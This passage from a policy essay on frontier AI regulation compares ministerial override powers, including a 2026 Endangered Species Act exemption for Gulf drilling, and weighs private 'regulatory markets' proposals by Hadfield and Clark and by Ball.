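Pete Hegseth used this power for the first time in March 2026, to exempt all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) granted the exemption based on his findings. It approved the request unanimously on 31 March after about 15 minutes of discussion, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by beSpacific.

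Regulators had concluded a year earlier that drilling could threaten the survival of the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remained, unless companies took precautions. The companies were already taking these precautions, and production had not stopped. Hegseth based his finding on lawsuits by environmental groups, which he said created uncertainty that threatened military readiness, according to Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026). The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and is permanent unless certain conditions arise.

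The courts have done little to test his reasons. In June a judge in Maryland dismissed a lawsuit over the regulators' scientific assessment because the exemption had made it irrelevant (Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026)). In November a court in Washington ruled that only appeals courts could hear challenges to the exemption, and dismissed claims against the national-security finding (RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026)). Environmental groups had meanwhile withdrawn their petitions in the appeals courts. In the remaining case, the oil industry and the government dispute whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption. The court let the American Petroleum Institute join, but not the Center for Biological Diversity (Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026)).

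Hegseth had to make a written finding, as a German minister would have. But nobody independent had to comment on it first, and the committee had no power to refuse him. If an AI law gave a defence secretary the same power, overrides would probably become the usual way to release any model the armed forces wanted.

### An override for frontier AI

An AI law could combine the better parts of these procedures. The regulator would publish the level of risk that the evidence supports, and the minister could not change that figure. An independent panel would comment within a week or so. The minister's approval would expire after a fixed time, and the law would limit the risk a minister could accept. If the reasons for an override had to stay secret, the legislature would still be told that it had happened.

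Ministers may prefer pressing the regulator privately for a false finding to overriding it openly. Suppose an open override does a minister as much political damage as 10 bad headlines, and getting caught applying private pressure does as much as 40. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, private pressure does 4 headlines' worth of damage on average, so the minister will probably choose it. If a public log of contacts and protection for whistleblowers raise the chance to 30%, the average rises to 12 and the open override becomes the better choice for the minister. Making overrides more embarrassing without also making secret pressure riskier could therefore lead to more false findings.

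The regulator might also refuse models too readily if it knew that a minister could approve them and take the blame. A limit that the government routinely ignores doesn't protect anyone, so if ministers overrode the regulator every month, the legislature should ask whether the standard was too strict.

### Handing the judgement to private bodies

Some proposals would take the judgement away from a public regulator. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, while industry standards leave private companies to make choices that belong to the public. They want governments to set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and governments would audit the results. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a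 system would regulate.

Ball proposes a voluntary version. A developer could ask a private body, authorised and overseen by the government, to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the private body? | The government | The government |
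| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Who chooses and pays the body? | The developer | The developer chooses, and presumably pays |
| What keeps the body strict? | Audits against outcomes set by the government | Government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom |

Under both proposals, a developer could look for the most lenient body, as the Gujarat factories in effect could. The government would have to notice and withdraw that body's licence. This could work for the frequent harms that Hadfield and Clark mention, such as fraudulent bank transactions, because a bad regulator's figures would soon look worse than a good one's. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a bad regulator this way. If a private regulator oversaw 20 models for ten years and accepted a yearly catastrophe risk of 10⁻³ from each, 10,000 times the objective used here, there would still be about an 82%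 chance that no catastrophe occurred.

The government would therefore have to judge the private regulator's reasoning, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy. Hadfield and Clark would also let it set outcomes as loose as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents, which leaves as much room for pressure as "adequate" does. The industry could then pressure both the private regulator and the officials who license it. Still, private regulators could probably pay experts better than a ministry can, and Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools for checking AI systems. The government could assign the regulators at random and pay them from a levy, but that would end the competition for clients that is supposed to drive the innovation.

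Ball's version has another weakness, because a developer that a private body rejects could stay outside the system and release its model anyway. A weak approval could also do more harm than under an ordinary regulator, since it would take away some victims' right to sue. But Ball would regulate the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so a developer couldn't pass by writing a narrow safety case for one product. Under either proposal, a developer should at least have to tell each new body about every earlier refusal.
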